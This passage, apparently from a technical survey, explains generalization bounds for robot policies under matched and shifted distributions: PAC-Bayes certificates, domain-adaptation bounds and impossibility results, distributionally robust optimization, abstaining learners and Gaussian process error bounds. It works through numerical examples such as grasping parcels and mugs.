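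On LIBERO-10, a set of simulated household tasks, this measure ranked tasks by failure rate about as well as disagreement between two separately trained policies, and was up to 50 times faster to compute. The inference is exact, but it applies to a model of coverage rather than to the policy's actions, so high variance doesn't mean the policy will fail. The measure also assumes that the embeddings separate unfamiliar observations from familiar ones, but Keller and colleagues do nothing in training to enforce this.

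## Generalization bounds when training and test conditions match

Unlike the uncertainty estimates discussed so far, a generalization bound gives a proven limit on how often a model will be wrong on new data. The easiest case for theory is a robot whose training and later conditions are drawn independently from the same distribution. This case has no distribution shift, so if a bound is useless here, there must be another reason.

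### From training error to a guarantee

The error rate on the training data is usually too optimistic, because training selects a model for its success on exactly those data. (A planner overestimates its chosen action for the same reason.) A bound allows for this selection by adding a penalty:

error on new data ≤ training error + complexity penalty

Without selection, an engineer fixes one policy, runs it in N random environments and counts the failures. By Hoeffding's inequality, the true failure rate exceeds the measured one by at most √(log(1/δ) / (2N)), with probability at least 1 − δ. For N = 1,000 and δ = 0.01, this margin is 0.048.

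If the engineer instead tries M policies and keeps the best, that policy's good result may be partly luck. A guarantee that holds for all M policies at once, and therefore for whichever one training selects, has the penalty √((log M + log(1/δ)) / (2N)), which is 0.065 for 50 policies. This guarantee relies on uniform convergence, meaning that the measured and true error rates are close for every policy at once.

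A network with a million weights of 32 bits each has 2^32,000,000 possible settings. The natural logarithm of that number is about 22 million, so the penalty for 1,000 environments is about 105. Since an error rate can't exceed 1, the bound is vacuous. Getting the penalty below 1 would take more than 11 million environments.

### Why capacity is a poor guide for large networks

The VC dimension, a subtler measure of capacity than the number of settings, is the largest number of inputs that a class of models can label in every possible way. Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, point out that for neural networks it is typically at least the number of parameters, so bounds based on it need about as many examples as parameters. On the MNIST digits, with 60,000 training images, a first layer of only 72 hidden units (about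 56,000 weights) is enough to make these bounds vacuous.

Rademacher complexity measures how well a class of models can fit random labels, and bounds based on it can account for the size of the weights. Dziugaite and Roy evaluated the best such bounds they knew on trained ReLU networks and found them vacuous too, although they note that better ones may exist under similar assumptions.

An experiment by Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, which Dziugaite and Roy describe, shows why capacity is the wrong quantity to base a bound on. Networks with millions of parameters reached almost zero training error on CIFAR-10 and still did well on new images. They also reached almost zero training error when the experimenters replaced the labels with random ones. With ten classes, a network fitted to random labels is wrong on 90% of new images. A penalty that depends only on what the network could fit is the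 same in both cases, so it must be at least 0.9 even for the network trained on the correct labels.

Uniform convergence can fail even when it is applied only to the networks that training actually produces. For example, a learner's classifiers might be right everywhere except on the exact mirror images of their training inputs. If inputs vary continuously, a new input almost never matches one of those mirror images, so the true error is zero. But if mirrored inputs are as common as the originals, the mirrored training set is an equally likely sample, and the classifier is wrong on all of it. For any sample, the learner could therefore have produced a classifier with a measured error of 1 on that sample and a true error of 0, so no penalty below 1 covers every classifier the learner could produce. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019) used this kind of argument to show the limits of uniform convergence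 for networks with more parameters than data.

### PAC-Bayes bounds

PAC-Bayes bounds (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") replace capacity with a measure of how far training moved the model. They apply to a probability distribution over models. Engineers choose a prior distribution P₀ before seeing the training data, and training then produces a second distribution P, called the posterior, which needn't be the Bayesian one. Majumdar, Farid and Sonar (2018), in *PAC-Bayes Control*, give this version for robot policies:

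C(P) ≤ Ĉ(P) + √( (KL(P‖P₀) + log(2√N/δ)) / (2N) )

- C(P) is the expected cost in new environments, averaged over the environments and over policies drawn from P. Costs lie between 0 and 1. If a failure costs 1 and a success 0, C(P) is the failure rate.
- Ĉ(P) is the average cost of the same policies in the training environments.
- KL(P‖P₀) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the posterior from the prior. It is zero if training changed nothing.
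- N is the number of training environments.
- δ is the probability of drawing a training set so unrepresentative that the bound fails.

For N = 1,000 and δ = 0.01, the term log(2√N/δ) is 8.75. With a divergence of 50, the penalty is √(58.75/2,000) = 0.17. With a divergence of 5,000, it is √(5,008.75/2,000) = 1.58, which makes the bound vacuous.

If both distributions are Gaussians of the same width, moving one weight by one standard deviation of the prior adds 0.5 to the divergence. A divergence of 50 therefore corresponds to 100 weights that each moved that far, and a divergence of 5,000 corresponds to 10,000 such weights. Weights that stay at their prior means add nothing, so a large network doesn't necessarily have a large penalty.

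The proof shows why the prior has to come first:

1. Take one policy, chosen without looking at the training environments. Let d be the divergence between its measured and true costs, Ĉ log(Ĉ/C) + (1 − Ĉ) log((1 − Ĉ)/(1 − C)). Large values of d are so rare that the average of e^(Nd) over all possible training sets is at most 2√N.
2. Since the prior doesn't depend on the training set, the same limit applies to policies drawn from it. By Markov's inequality, their average of e^(Nd) on the actual training set is at most 2√N/δ, with probability at least 1 − δ.
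3. For any quantity, the average under P is at most KL(P‖P₀) plus the logarithm of the average of its exponential under P₀. The average of Nd under P is therefore at most KL(P‖P₀) + log(2√N/δ).
4. Dividing by N limits the divergence between the average costs. Two costs with divergence d differ by at most √(d/2), which gives the formula above.

Solving for the true cost without the simplification in step 4 gives a tighter bound. With a divergence of 50 and no failures in training, the certified failure rate is 5.7% instead of 17%. With 10% failures in training, it is 23% instead of 27%.

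Dziugaite and Roy used this approach to compute what they believed were the first non-vacuous bounds for modern networks with more parameters than training examples. They trained networks on a two-class version of MNIST in the ordinary way, then searched for a wide Gaussian around the trained weights such that most networks drawn from it still classified the training images correctly. The width matters because a very narrow Gaussian has a large divergence from the prior. Their error bounds were between 16% and 22%, for networks with millions of parameters trained on tens of thousands of images.

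A bound computed from held-out images was about 3%, so the PAC-Bayes bound was at least five times as large. That PAC-Bayes bound also applies to a network that draws its weights at random for every prediction. The result was an advance in explaining why networks generalize, but an engineer with spare images would have learned more by testing the network on them.

### Counting environments instead of time steps

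A robot's successive observations depend on each other, so they can't count as independent samples.

Majumdar and colleagues avoid this problem by counting a complete run in one environment as one sample. The environment includes everything outside the robot that affects the run, such as the arrangement of obstacles, the object to grasp or a gust of wind. A thousand runs of 100 steps count as 1,000 samples, and the steps within a run can depend on each other in any way. They also measure performance on the policy's own runs, which include the consequences of its mistakes. Held-out demonstrations do not.

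In exchange, engineers must be able to run any candidate policy in every training environment, which usually requires a simulator. They then train by minimizing the whole right-hand side of the bound. At deployment, the robot draws a policy from P before each run.

*Probably Approximately Correct Vision-Based Planning using Motion Primitives* (Veer and Majumdar, 2020) extended the method to planners that use depth images to choose short movements. *Generalization Guarantees for Imitation Learning* (Ren, Veer and Majumdar, 2020) applied it to policies that start from human demonstrations. All the guarantees in the table hold with probability 0.99 over the draw of the training environments.

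| Task | Source | Training environments | Guaranteed performance | Measured, new simulated environments | Measured, hardware |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ground vehicle avoiding obstacles | Majumdar and colleagues | 100 | 82.2% | 91.3% | – |
| Same task, more data | Majumdar and colleagues | 10,000 | 90.4% | 91.7% | – |
| Grasping varied objects | Majumdar and colleagues | 2,000 | 70.6% | 82.0% | – |
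| Small drone avoiding obstacles | Majumdar and colleagues | 1,000 | 88.6% | – | 18 of 20 |
| Drone in a cluttered tunnel | Veer and Majumdar | 4,000 | 78.5% | 81.6% | – |
| Four-legged robot on slopes | Veer and Majumdar | 4,000 | 79.3% | 82.2% | – |
| Grasping mugs | Ren and colleagues | 500 | 93.0% | 98.4% | 74 of 75 |
| Pushing boxes, easier version | Ren and colleagues | 1,000 | 88.8% | 93.7% | 39 of 45 |
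| Pushing boxes, harder version | Ren and colleagues | 1,000 | 79.1% | 86.4% | 36 of 45 |
| Driving around furniture | Ren and colleagues | 1,000 | 74.1% | 79.9% | – |

Every guarantee is informative, and in simulation each is between 1 and 12 percentage points below the measured value. Roy and colleagues therefore overstate the case, at least for these tasks, when they say that traditional methods can bound performance only loosely, if at all. However, the percentages don't all measure the same thing. For Veer and Majumdar's two robots, they measure the share of the flight time or distance that the robot completed, so a drone that always crashed 78.5% of the way through would meet its guarantee without finishing any course.

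The bounds are this tight partly because training could change very little. The ground vehicle chose among 50 steering rules, and with a uniform prior over them the divergence can't exceed log 50, or about 3.9. Ren and colleagues first trained a network to imitate demonstrations, with an extra input of five or ten random numbers that selects among different ways to do the task. They then froze the network's weights and adjusted only the distribution of those numbers. The frozen weights are the same in the prior and the posterior, so they add nothing to the divergence. For the mugs, this adjustment raised success from 83.3% to 98.4%.

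In principle, the same method could certify an adjustment to a large pretrained policy, since the formula doesn't depend on the size of the frozen part. The adjustment would have to be small, because with 1,000 environments a penalty of 0.1 allows a divergence of only about 11. The pretraining data also couldn't include the environments used for the certificate. None of the three papers tests a VLA policy.

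A held-out test can again give a stronger guarantee. Ren and colleagues checked their bound by running the mug policy in 500 new simulated environments. A standard bound based on that test alone would certify a success rate of about 96%, compared with 93.0% from the PAC-Bayes bound. But the test needs 500 additional environments, while the PAC-Bayes bound uses the same environments for training and certification. Reusing them is most valuable when each environment is expensive, as with real objects or real rooms.

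The PAC-Bayes guarantee also covers an average over policies drawn from P, so one particular draw could be worse. Farid, Veer and colleagues (2021), in *Task-Driven Detection of Distribution Shifts with Statistical Guarantees for Robot Learning*, use a version that applies to a single policy, drawn once and then kept. It replaces the Kullback–Leibler divergence with the Rényi divergence, which is at least as large, and the logarithmic term for 1,000 environments rises from 8.75 to about 20. If the divergence is still 50, the penalty increases only from 0.17 to 0.19. (They use violations of this bound as a sign that conditions have shifted.)

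### An average says little about the mug on the table

A robot couldn't use even a perfectly tight bound to predict when it is about to fail. Simeone and Romano (2025) state in *Uncertainty Quantification and Data Efficiency in AI* that such bounds give no usable measure of uncertainty for individual inputs.

Suppose a mug-grasping policy has a true success rate of 93%. It might succeed 93% of the time on every kind of mug, or it might always succeed on ceramic mugs and always fail on glass ones, which depth cameras detect poorly and which make up 7% of the distribution. The certificate is the same in both cases, so it can't be used to predict that the policy will fail on a glass mug. The probability of 0.99 doesn't help, because it describes the draw of the training set and not the next grasp.

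Engineers can get a finer guarantee by testing each kind of mug separately, but this requires more data. For a fixed policy, 1,000 test runs gave a penalty of 0.048. Splitting them into ten kinds of mug, with 100 runs each, raises the penalty for each kind to 0.19 if all ten guarantees must hold together with probability 0.99. For a single mug tested once, the penalty is 1.5, which makes the guarantee vacuous. A guarantee for one particular input would need further assumptions, such as that the policy performs similarly on similar mugs.

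The certificate also does not change the model's own confidence. The theorem applies to any loss between 0 and 1, so an engineer could use it to bound the Brier score instead of the failure rate. But the Brier score is also an average, so it can be low even when the model is severely overconfident on a rare kind of mug.

### What a certificate can cover

Supporters of these bounds can reply that many engineering decisions concern averages. A company can use a guarantee of at most 70 expected failures per 1,000 mugs to decide whether to install the mug-grasping robot and how many people should be on hand to help.

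Training on the bound can also improve the policy. Majumdar and colleagues trained a second grasping network with the same architecture but without the penalty, and it succeeded on about 78% of new objects, compared with 82% for the network trained on the bound. This is only one comparison and the difference is modest, but it is consistent with the penalty's purpose of preventing overfitting to the training objects.

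For the certificate to apply, the range of conditions has to be a probability distribution from which engineers can draw training environments and from which the robot's later environments also come. They don't need to write the distribution down. But a list of permitted objects isn't enough, because the frequencies matter too, as they did when slippery film became more common among the grasp predictor's parcels. (Some bounds allow for a limited shift between training and use.)

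Collecting more data from the same range of conditions doesn't extend that range. Sun, Bilaloglu and colleagues (2026) illustrate this in *Ergodic Control and Controlled Diffusion for Robot Learning* with a learner that has to find a hidden rectangle by testing points on a grid inside a fixed square. A finer grid locates the edges inside the square more precisely, but even an infinitely fine grid gives no information about the part of the rectangle outside the square.

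The range must also include everything that affects the outcome, even if no sensor measures it. A certificate from a simulator with one motor stiffness doesn't apply to a robot with another. Ren and colleagues trained entirely in simulation, so their theorem doesn't strictly cover their physical arm. In the easier box-pushing task, two of three sets of 15 hardware trials fell below the guaranteed 88.8%, with 12 and 13 successes. Ren and colleagues suspect that imperfect depth images and small differences in dynamics caused the shortfall.

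These trials are too few to show that the hardware missed the guaranteed rate. A policy that succeeded exactly 88.8% of the time would average 40 successes in 45 trials, and the arm had 39. The evidence that the hardware did worse than the simulation is slightly stronger. At the simulated rate of 93.7%, 39 or fewer successes would occur about 6% of the time if the trials were independent.

Finally, the training environments must be drawn independently from the range that the certificate covers. Majumdar and colleagues drew their 2,000 objects at random from a database of more than 50,000, so their certificate applies to new objects from that database. Ren and colleagues started from 50 mug shapes, divided them among demonstrations, training and testing, and rescaled each at random to make many versions. Their 500 training environments therefore contain fewer than 50 original shapes. Strictly,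 the theorem covers new sizes and positions of the training shapes, not mugs in general. The 98.4% success rate on the test shapes is good evidence that the policy also works on other mugs, but the bound does not guarantee it.

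## Guarantees when the test distribution differs

A low failure rate in the laboratory does not bound the failure rate in a warehouse unless there is a limit on how much the two places differ. Some theorems use a measurement of that difference or assume a limit on it, and others apply to learners that can abstain from making a prediction.

### A bound with one unknown term

The best-known theorem of this kind comes from Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. It applies to classifiers with two labels, such as "holds" and "slips". The learner has labelled examples from the laboratory and unlabelled images from the warehouse. For every classifier h in a class H,

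error in the warehouse ≤ error in the laboratory + ½d + λ

- d is the divergence. Take two classifiers in H and compare how often they disagree in the laboratory with how often they disagree in the warehouse. The largest such difference over all pairs is ½d, which lies between 0 and 1.
- λ is the laboratory error plus the warehouse error of the best joint classifier, the one in H with the smallest sum of the two.

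A further term allows for estimating d from a finite number of images. The proof is short:

1. Call the best joint classifier h*. Whenever h is wrong in the warehouse, either h* is wrong too, or h and h* disagree. The warehouse error of h is therefore at most the warehouse error of h* plus the rate of disagreement there.
2. By the definition of d, the two classifiers disagree in the warehouse at most ½d more often than in the laboratory.
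3. When they disagree in the laboratory, one of them is wrong. Their rate of disagreement there is at most the sum of their laboratory errors.
4. Adding these up gives the bound, because the two errors of h* make λ.

With a laboratory error of 5%, a ½d of 0.10 and a λ of 0.04, the warehouse error is at most 19%.

Engineers can measure the laboratory error, and they can estimate the divergence from unlabeled images, for instance by training a classifier to tell the two sites apart. But estimating λ requires labels from the warehouse, because λ includes an error rate there. As Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues point out, anyone with enough of those labels wouldn't need to adapt a laboratory classifier. In their experiments, which classify product reviews as positive or negative, they treat λ as negligible. That is reasonable for reviews, since words of praise mean about the same thing for books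 and for kitchenware.

The assumption that λ is small is less reasonable for robots. Suppose the gripper's pads wear down, so that the outcome changes for 30% of grasps, although the images look the same. Any classifier is wrong about each of those images either before the wear or after it, so λ is at least 0.30. The divergence is zero, and no number of unlabelled images would reveal the problem.

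*General and Estimable Learning Bound Unifying Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2025) criticises earlier bounds because their measures of how labels change cannot be estimated, and proposes a bound meant to fix this. But estimating such a change requires either labels from the new site or an assumption in their place.

### Why separable sites make the bound vacuous

Suppose the laboratory has a grey floor and the warehouse a yellow one, so every image shows where it was taken. If H is a rich class of networks, it contains one that always outputs "holds" and another that outputs "slips" when the floor is yellow and "holds" otherwise. These two agree on every laboratory image and disagree on every warehouse image, so ½d is 1. The bound then allows an error rate of 100%, even if the trained predictor does not use the floor colour and is correct on every image from both sites.

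Like a capacity bound, the divergence depends on what the networks in H could do, regardless of which one training produced. A modern network can very probably tell two buildings apart by their lighting, floor or camera position, so ½d would be close to 1 for most real moves between buildings.

*Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Stavropoulos, 2026) describes a refined version that fixes one of the two classifiers as the trained one and searches only over the other. This doesn't help here, because a network that matches the trained predictor on grey floors and outputs the opposite label on yellow ones still gives a difference of 1.

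The bound can also be uninformative for much simpler classes. In the review experiments, Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues used linear classifiers on 1,600 word and phrase counts. With clothing reviews as the target and books or DVDs as the source, the estimated distance alone was well above ½, the error rate of random guessing. The finite-sample term is far larger, about 9.7 for 5,000 unlabelled reviews from each domain and a 1% chance that the bound fails. Reducing it to 0.1 would take nearly 100 million reviews from each. The researchers say they have too little data for the bound to give meaningful numbers.

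The theory was still a useful guide, because classifiers trained on more distant product types made more errors. A related bound applies when engineers can label some examples at the new site. For values similar to those in the review experiments, once there are about 3,130 labelled target examples, this bound is lowest when the classifier is trained without any source data, however much is available.

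### Making the sites look alike

If the divergence is too large, one response is to train the network to discard whatever distinguishes the sites. Paudel describes domain adaptation for robots as learning features that stay the same under the shift. *On Learning Invariant Representations for Domain Adaptation* shows by counterexample that such features and a low source error do not guarantee a low target error.

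For example, suppose half the parcels at each site are shiny, and the shiny ones slip in the laboratory but the matt ones slip in the dusty warehouse. A classifier that uses both shine and floor colour is right everywhere, so λ is 0. If training removes floor colour, only shine is left. Shine has the same distribution at both sites, so the divergence, which engineers can measure, falls to 0. But a predictor that is always right in the laboratory is now always wrong in the warehouse, and λ, which engineers can't measure, rises to 1.

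### What no learner can do

*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) proves that no algorithm can avoid these terms without warehouse labels or further assumptions. The results hold even under covariate shift, where the same input has the same correct label at both sites.

Their main construction puts the inputs on a line. Suppose laboratory parcels weigh an odd number of grams, from 1 to 999, and warehouse parcels an even number, from 2 to 1,000. Each classifier in H predicts "holds" below some cutoff weight and "slips" above it. Two such classifiers disagree only on weights between their cutoffs, and any such range contains almost the same fraction of the odd weights as of the even weights, so ½d is 0.002.

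Suppose every grasp in the laboratory holds, and no object weight occurs in both the laboratory and the warehouse. The warehouse grasps could then all hold or all slip. Both cases satisfy the covariate shift assumption, which only requires that grasps on objects of the same weight succeed equally often at both sites. The learner receives the same data in both cases, so it returns the same classifier, and that classifier's error rates on warehouse grasps in the two cases add up to 100%. It is therefore wrong at least half the time in at least one of them. More data of the same kind can't change this.

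Camera images have the same property as the seemingly contrived odd and even weights. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues point out that when possible inputs far outnumber the samples, the same input is unlikely to appear in both the training and test data. We can then infer almost nothing about the new site from the assumption that identical images have identical outcomes.

A small λ isn't enough on its own either. Suppose no laboratory parcel is wrapped in film and every warehouse parcel is. The rules "everything holds" and "film slips" are both perfect in the laboratory, and one of them is also perfect in the warehouse, so λ is 0. But a learner can't tell from the laboratory data which rule works in the warehouse. A small divergence and a small λ together are enough for learning.

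A common remedy is reweighting, which gives extra weight to the laboratory examples that resemble warehouse inputs. It can work very well or fail completely. Suppose laboratory parcels are spread evenly over a shine scale from 0 to 100. Those below 85 hold, those from 85 to 95 slip, and those above 95 hold again because they have a rough coating. All warehouse parcels are above 95. A classifier that predicts slipping above a single cut-off makes the fewest laboratory errors with the cut-off at 85, so it wrongly predicts that every warehouse parcel slips. Reweighting moves the cut-off to 100, and the classifier then correctly predicts that they all hold.

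Reweighting reduces the error from 100% to 0% if the warehouse parcels have the same coating, but raises it from 0% to 100% if they have a slippery one, which breaks the covariate shift assumption. The learner's data are the same in both cases.

Predicting a set of possible labels instead of one label doesn't avoid the problem. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) proves that no method can guarantee useful sets that cover every class at the required rate without either labels from the test distribution or some restriction on how that distribution's labels relate to its inputs.

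### Assumptions that make learning possible

Laboratory error can bound warehouse error if we assume covariate shift and a limit on how rare any warehouse input is in the laboratory. *Theoretical Analysis of Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, 2012) defines the weight ratio C as the smallest value of an input's laboratory probability divided by its warehouse probability. The warehouse error is then at most the laboratory error divided by C.

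Of the grasps scored 0.95, one in ten involved film in the laboratory and six in ten in the warehouse, so C is 0.1/0.6, or one sixth. The laboratory failure rate of 5% gives a limit of 30%, which equals the warehouse rate in that example. The limit is useful only because the laboratory error was small, since an error of 20% would give a limit of 120%. If film had never appeared in the laboratory, C would be zero and there would be no limit.

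Another possible assumption is smoothness, which means that few parcels lie near the boundary between "holds" and "slips". Each warehouse parcel can then take the label of the most similar laboratory parcel. Ben-David gives a guarantee for this method that also requires covariate shift and a positive weight ratio. Part of the error shrinks only as m^(−1/(n+1)), where m is the number of laboratory examples and n is the number of input dimensions. With ten dimensions, halving that part takes 2,048 times as many examples, and a camera image has thousands of dimensions.

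Ben-David and Urner show in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* that learning can require an impractical number of examples even under strong assumptions. They assume covariate shift, a weight ratio of at least one half, and a very simple known class (of VC dimension 1) that contains a perfect classifier for the target. For some such classes, the number of labelled and unlabelled examples needed grows with the square root of the number of possible inputs. For black-and-white images of only 10 × 10 pixels, reaching an error of 10% with 90% confidence would take at least 870 trillion examples. This is a worst case, and real images are far more regular, but a guarantee that relies on this regularity has to assume it.

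### Preparing for the worst nearby distribution

Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) replaces knowledge of the new distribution with a limit on its distance from the training distribution P. Engineers choose a distance measure D and a radius ρ, and then look for the policy that minimizes

the largest expected cost under any distribution Q with D(Q, P) ≤ ρ

If the real shift lies within the radius, the policy's expected cost can't exceed this worst case (apart from the error in estimating P from data), but the radius is hard to choose.

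Take the Kullback–Leibler divergence as the distance, and consider the laboratory grasps scored 0.95, of which 5% fail. The worst distribution within the radius makes those failures as common as the radius allows. Its failure rate q is the solution above 5% of

q log(q/0.05) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/0.95) = ρ

When the share of film parcels rises from one in ten to six in ten, the divergence between the two distributions is about 0.75, and the true failure rate is then 30%.

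| Radius ρ | Worst-case failure rate | Includes the real shift |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 5% | no |
| 0.1 | 17% | no |
| 0.8 | 49% | yes |
| 2 | 82% | yes |
| 3 | 100% | yes |

A company that chose a radius of 0.1 would prepare for 170 failures per thousand such grasps but get 300. A radius of 0.8 covers the real shift but can make the robot too cautious. Suppose calling a person costs 1 unit and a failed grasp costs 3. Grasping in the real warehouse costs 0.3 × 3 = 0.9 on average, so the robot should grasp. In the worst case within the larger radius, grasping costs 0.49 × 3 = 1.47 on average, so a robot that plans for that case calls a person for every one of these parcels.

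An engineer can't determine the right radius from laboratory data, and one who had measured the new mix of parcels could train for that mix directly. The Kullback–Leibler divergence also becomes infinite if the warehouse has any kind of parcel that the laboratory never had, so no finite radius covers that warehouse. The Wasserstein distance, which measures how far inputs have to move to turn one distribution into the other, allows new inputs. But it needs a meaningful distance between inputs, and pixel values are a poor basis for one.

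In *Distributionally Robust Policy Learning via Adversarial Environment Generation*, Ren and Majumdar (2021) used DRO to train a grasping policy for a robot arm. They placed a Wasserstein ball in the feature space of a generative model and trained the policy on difficult objects from within it. On hardware, the policy did better than one trained with domain randomization. This is good evidence for DRO as a training method, but it doesn't show that an unfamiliar warehouse would fall inside the ball.

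### Abstaining until the answer is certain

A learner that may abstain can work with much weaker assumptions about where its inputs come from. The most demanding version is KWIK, short for "knows what it knows", which Li, Littman and Walsh introduced in 2008. The protocol repeats these steps:

1. The learner receives an input. An adversary may have chosen it.
2. The learner either predicts the output or abstains.
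3. If it abstains, it observes the output, possibly with noise.

With probability at least 1 − δ, every prediction in the run must be within ε of the truth, and the number of abstentions must stay below a fixed limit. The protocol doesn't assume that inputs come from a distribution, so a distribution shift can't break the guarantee.

If the hypothesis class is finite and the observations have no noise, the learner can keep every hypothesis that fits the observations so far and predict only when all of these hypotheses agree. For example, suppose a gripper holds every parcel up to some maximum weight, and the hypotheses are that this maximum is 1, 2, 3 or 4 kg.

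| Parcel | Hypotheses left | Learner's output | Observation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 kg | 1, 2, 3, 4 | "holds" | – |
| 2.5 kg | 1, 2, 3, 4 | abstains | it holds |
| 3.5 kg | 3, 4 | abstains | it slips |
| 2.8 kg | 3 | "holds" | – |

Each abstention removes at least one hypothesis, so a class of M hypotheses causes at most M − 1 abstentions. The learner's predictions are guaranteed to be correct only if the class contains the true hypothesis. If the real maximum were 2.7 kg, the observations would be the same and the final prediction would be wrong.

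Some infinite classes can also be learned with few abstentions. If the output is a noiseless, unknown linear function of ten input variables, the learner needs to abstain at most ten times, because every later input is a linear combination of the inputs it abstained on. Noise increases the number of observations needed. Estimating a single success probability to within 0.1, with 99% confidence, takes about 265 trials by Hoeffding's inequality.

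When the hypothesis class is rich, a KWIK learner can end up abstaining on almost every input. If parcels are described by 20 yes-or-no features and exactly one of the 1,048,576 combinations slips, a learner that always predicts "holds" for untried combinations makes one mistake. A KWIK learner may have to abstain 1,048,575 times, since each new combination could be the one that slips. With a large network, some setting of the weights nearly always fits all past data and gives the opposite answer on a new image, so a KWIK learner would almost never predict.

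Li and colleagues developed KWIK for reinforcement learning, where the usual strategy is to treat unknown outcomes as attractive so that the agent tries them. That strategy is risky on a physical robot. In *Provably Efficient Learning with Typed Parametric Models* (2009), Brunskill, Leffler and colleagues tested a closely related learner on a small robot driving over varied terrain. The learner's dynamics model had only a few parameters for each type of terrain. Roy and colleagues list KWIK among the attempts that had not led to a practical solution, and the fact that it scales poorly to rich model classes is a good reason to agree.

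### Abstaining on individual inputs

*Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) presents a learner that needs no feedback. The learner receives labelled training examples and a batch of unlabelled test inputs, which can come from any distribution or from an adversary. It returns a selective classifier, which predicts on some inputs and abstains on others.

The algorithm first fits a classifier h to the training data. Then, unlike an ensemble, it searches the class for another classifier that agrees with h on the training data but disagrees with it on many test inputs. It abstains wherever the two disagree, and repeats the search until every classifier that agrees with h on the training data also agrees with it on all but a small share of the remaining test inputs.

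Suppose a robot's grip holds on laboratory parcels up to 2 kg and slips on those above 3 kg, and no laboratory parcel weighs between 2 and 3 kg. Any cut-off in that range fits the data. If many warehouse parcels fall in the range, the selective classifier therefore abstains on them and predicts on the rest.

If some classifier in the class is right at both sites, then with high probability the learner predicts wrongly on only a small share of test inputs and abstains on only a small share of new training-site inputs. Both shares fall roughly as √(v/n), where v is the VC dimension of the class and n is the size of each sample. The abstention rate at the new site exceeds the rate at the training site by at most the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the two sites in the probability of any set of inputs. If every warehouse parcel weighs between 2 and 3 kg and no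 training parcel does, this distance is 1 and the robot may abstain every time.

The difference between grey and yellow floors is a problem for this method, as it was for the divergence bound. A large network could agree with h in the laboratory and disagree with it on every yellow floor, so the algorithm would abstain throughout the warehouse. The original experiments were on classifying handwritten letters, and there seem to be no trials of the method on robots.

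An engineer might want a certificate that the robot predicts on at least a share β of warehouse inputs, with an error rate of at most α among those predictions. *Certify or Refuse* (2026) proves that a valid procedure must nearly always refuse to issue this certificate, however much data it has, if the share of inputs from regions with no training data exceeds 1 − (1 − α)β. For α = 0.05 and β = 0.8, the threshold is 24%. At that threshold, 76% of inputs come from regions with training data, so the robot can reach 80% only by also predicting on inputs from regions without any, which must make up at least 4% of the total. If it gets that 4% wrong and the rest right, its error rate is 4/80, or exactly 5%.

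### Testing before deployment

Testable learning with distribution shift, which Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan introduced, makes one decision for the whole site. From labelled laboratory data and unlabelled warehouse images, the learner either accepts and returns a classifier, or rejects the warehouse. In the standard version, as Stavropoulos sets it out, two conditions hold with high probability:

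- If the learner accepts, the warehouse error is at most λ + opt + ε, where opt is the lowest laboratory error in the class and ε is a chosen margin.
- If the inputs at the two sites have the same distribution, the learner accepts.

One such test multiplies the classifier's output by products of the input features, averages each result at each site, and rejects if any average differs between sites by more than a small tolerance.

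Stavropoulos's new version removes opt from the limit by training the classifier for multiaccuracy, which requires that, for every classifier f in the class, the trained classifier disagrees with f at most slightly more often than the labels do. If nothing changes between the sites and the best classifier is wrong 5% of the time, λ is 10%, so the old limit is 15% + ε and the new one is 10% + ε. Stavropoulos also shows that the number of examples needed depends on the class's Rademacher complexity, its ability to fit random labels, which is high for large networks.

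Computation is a further obstacle. The known efficient methods assume that laboratory inputs follow a convenient distribution, such as a Gaussian, but they allow any warehouse distribution. For classifiers with a single flat boundary in k dimensions, the known running time is about k^(1/ε²), and a lower bound for a broad family of algorithms is about k^(1/ε). With 100 dimensions and ε = 0.1, ignoring constants and logarithms, the known running time is 10^200 steps and the lower bound is 10^20.

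The theorem requires the learner to accept when the input distributions are identical but allows it to reject otherwise, so a slight, harmless change in lighting could lead it to reject a warehouse where the robot would work well. *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (Goel, Shetty and colleagues, 2024) gives versions that tolerate moderate shift, but only for classes such as decision trees and under assumptions about the training distribution. This work is theoretical, and none of it appears to have been run on a robot.

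A worn gripper would still pass the test, because its images have the same distribution as before and the learner has to accept in that case. The guarantee holds because the limit includes λ, which is at least 0.30 in that example, but the robot cannot calculate λ.

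## Error bounds for Gaussian process models of robot dynamics

Theorems for a changed test distribution need a limit on how far it can differ from the training distribution. Certain error bounds for Gaussian process models need no such limit, because they make no assumption about where the inputs come from. They still hold when a robot moves into a new region or chooses its own next measurement. However, they assume that one fixed function produces all the data, and that an engineer knows a limit on how complicated that function is.

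### A prediction with its own width

Suppose an engineer wants to learn the friction torque f(x) in a robot's joint at speed x. Each measurement is the true torque plus noise. Gaussian process regression starts from a kernel k(x, x′), which sets how closely the torques at two speeds should be related. A common choice is the squared exponential kernel, exp(−(x − x′)² / (2ℓ²)), where ℓ is the length scale. The model then predicts a mean and a variance at every speed:

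μ(x) = k(x)ᵀ (K + λI)⁻¹ y

σ²(x) = k(x, x) − k(x)ᵀ (K + λI)⁻¹ k(x)

Here y is the vector of measured torques, k(x) is the vector of kernel values between x and the measured speeds, K is the matrix of kernel values among the measured speeds, and λ is the noise variance the model assumes.

With a length scale of 1 rad/s, λ = 0.01 and one measurement each at 1 and 5 rad/s, σ is 0.10 at those two speeds. It rises to 0.98 halfway between them and to 1.00, its value before any data, at 10 rad/s. This suits a robot because, unlike the dropout network in the parcel-width example, the model becomes uncertain between two clusters of data. Its mean also returns to zero far from the data, and neither formula needs approximate inference. (Keller and colleagues' score for VLA policies uses the same variance.)

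The variance σ² depends only on where the robot has measured, because the measured torques y don't appear in its formula. If the joint's lubricant dries out and the friction doubles, new readings will differ from the old ones, but σ will be the same as if they had matched. Turning the variance into a limit on the error requires a multiplier and further assumptions.

### The uniform error bound

The bound has the form

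|f(x) − μ(x)| ≤ βσ(x)

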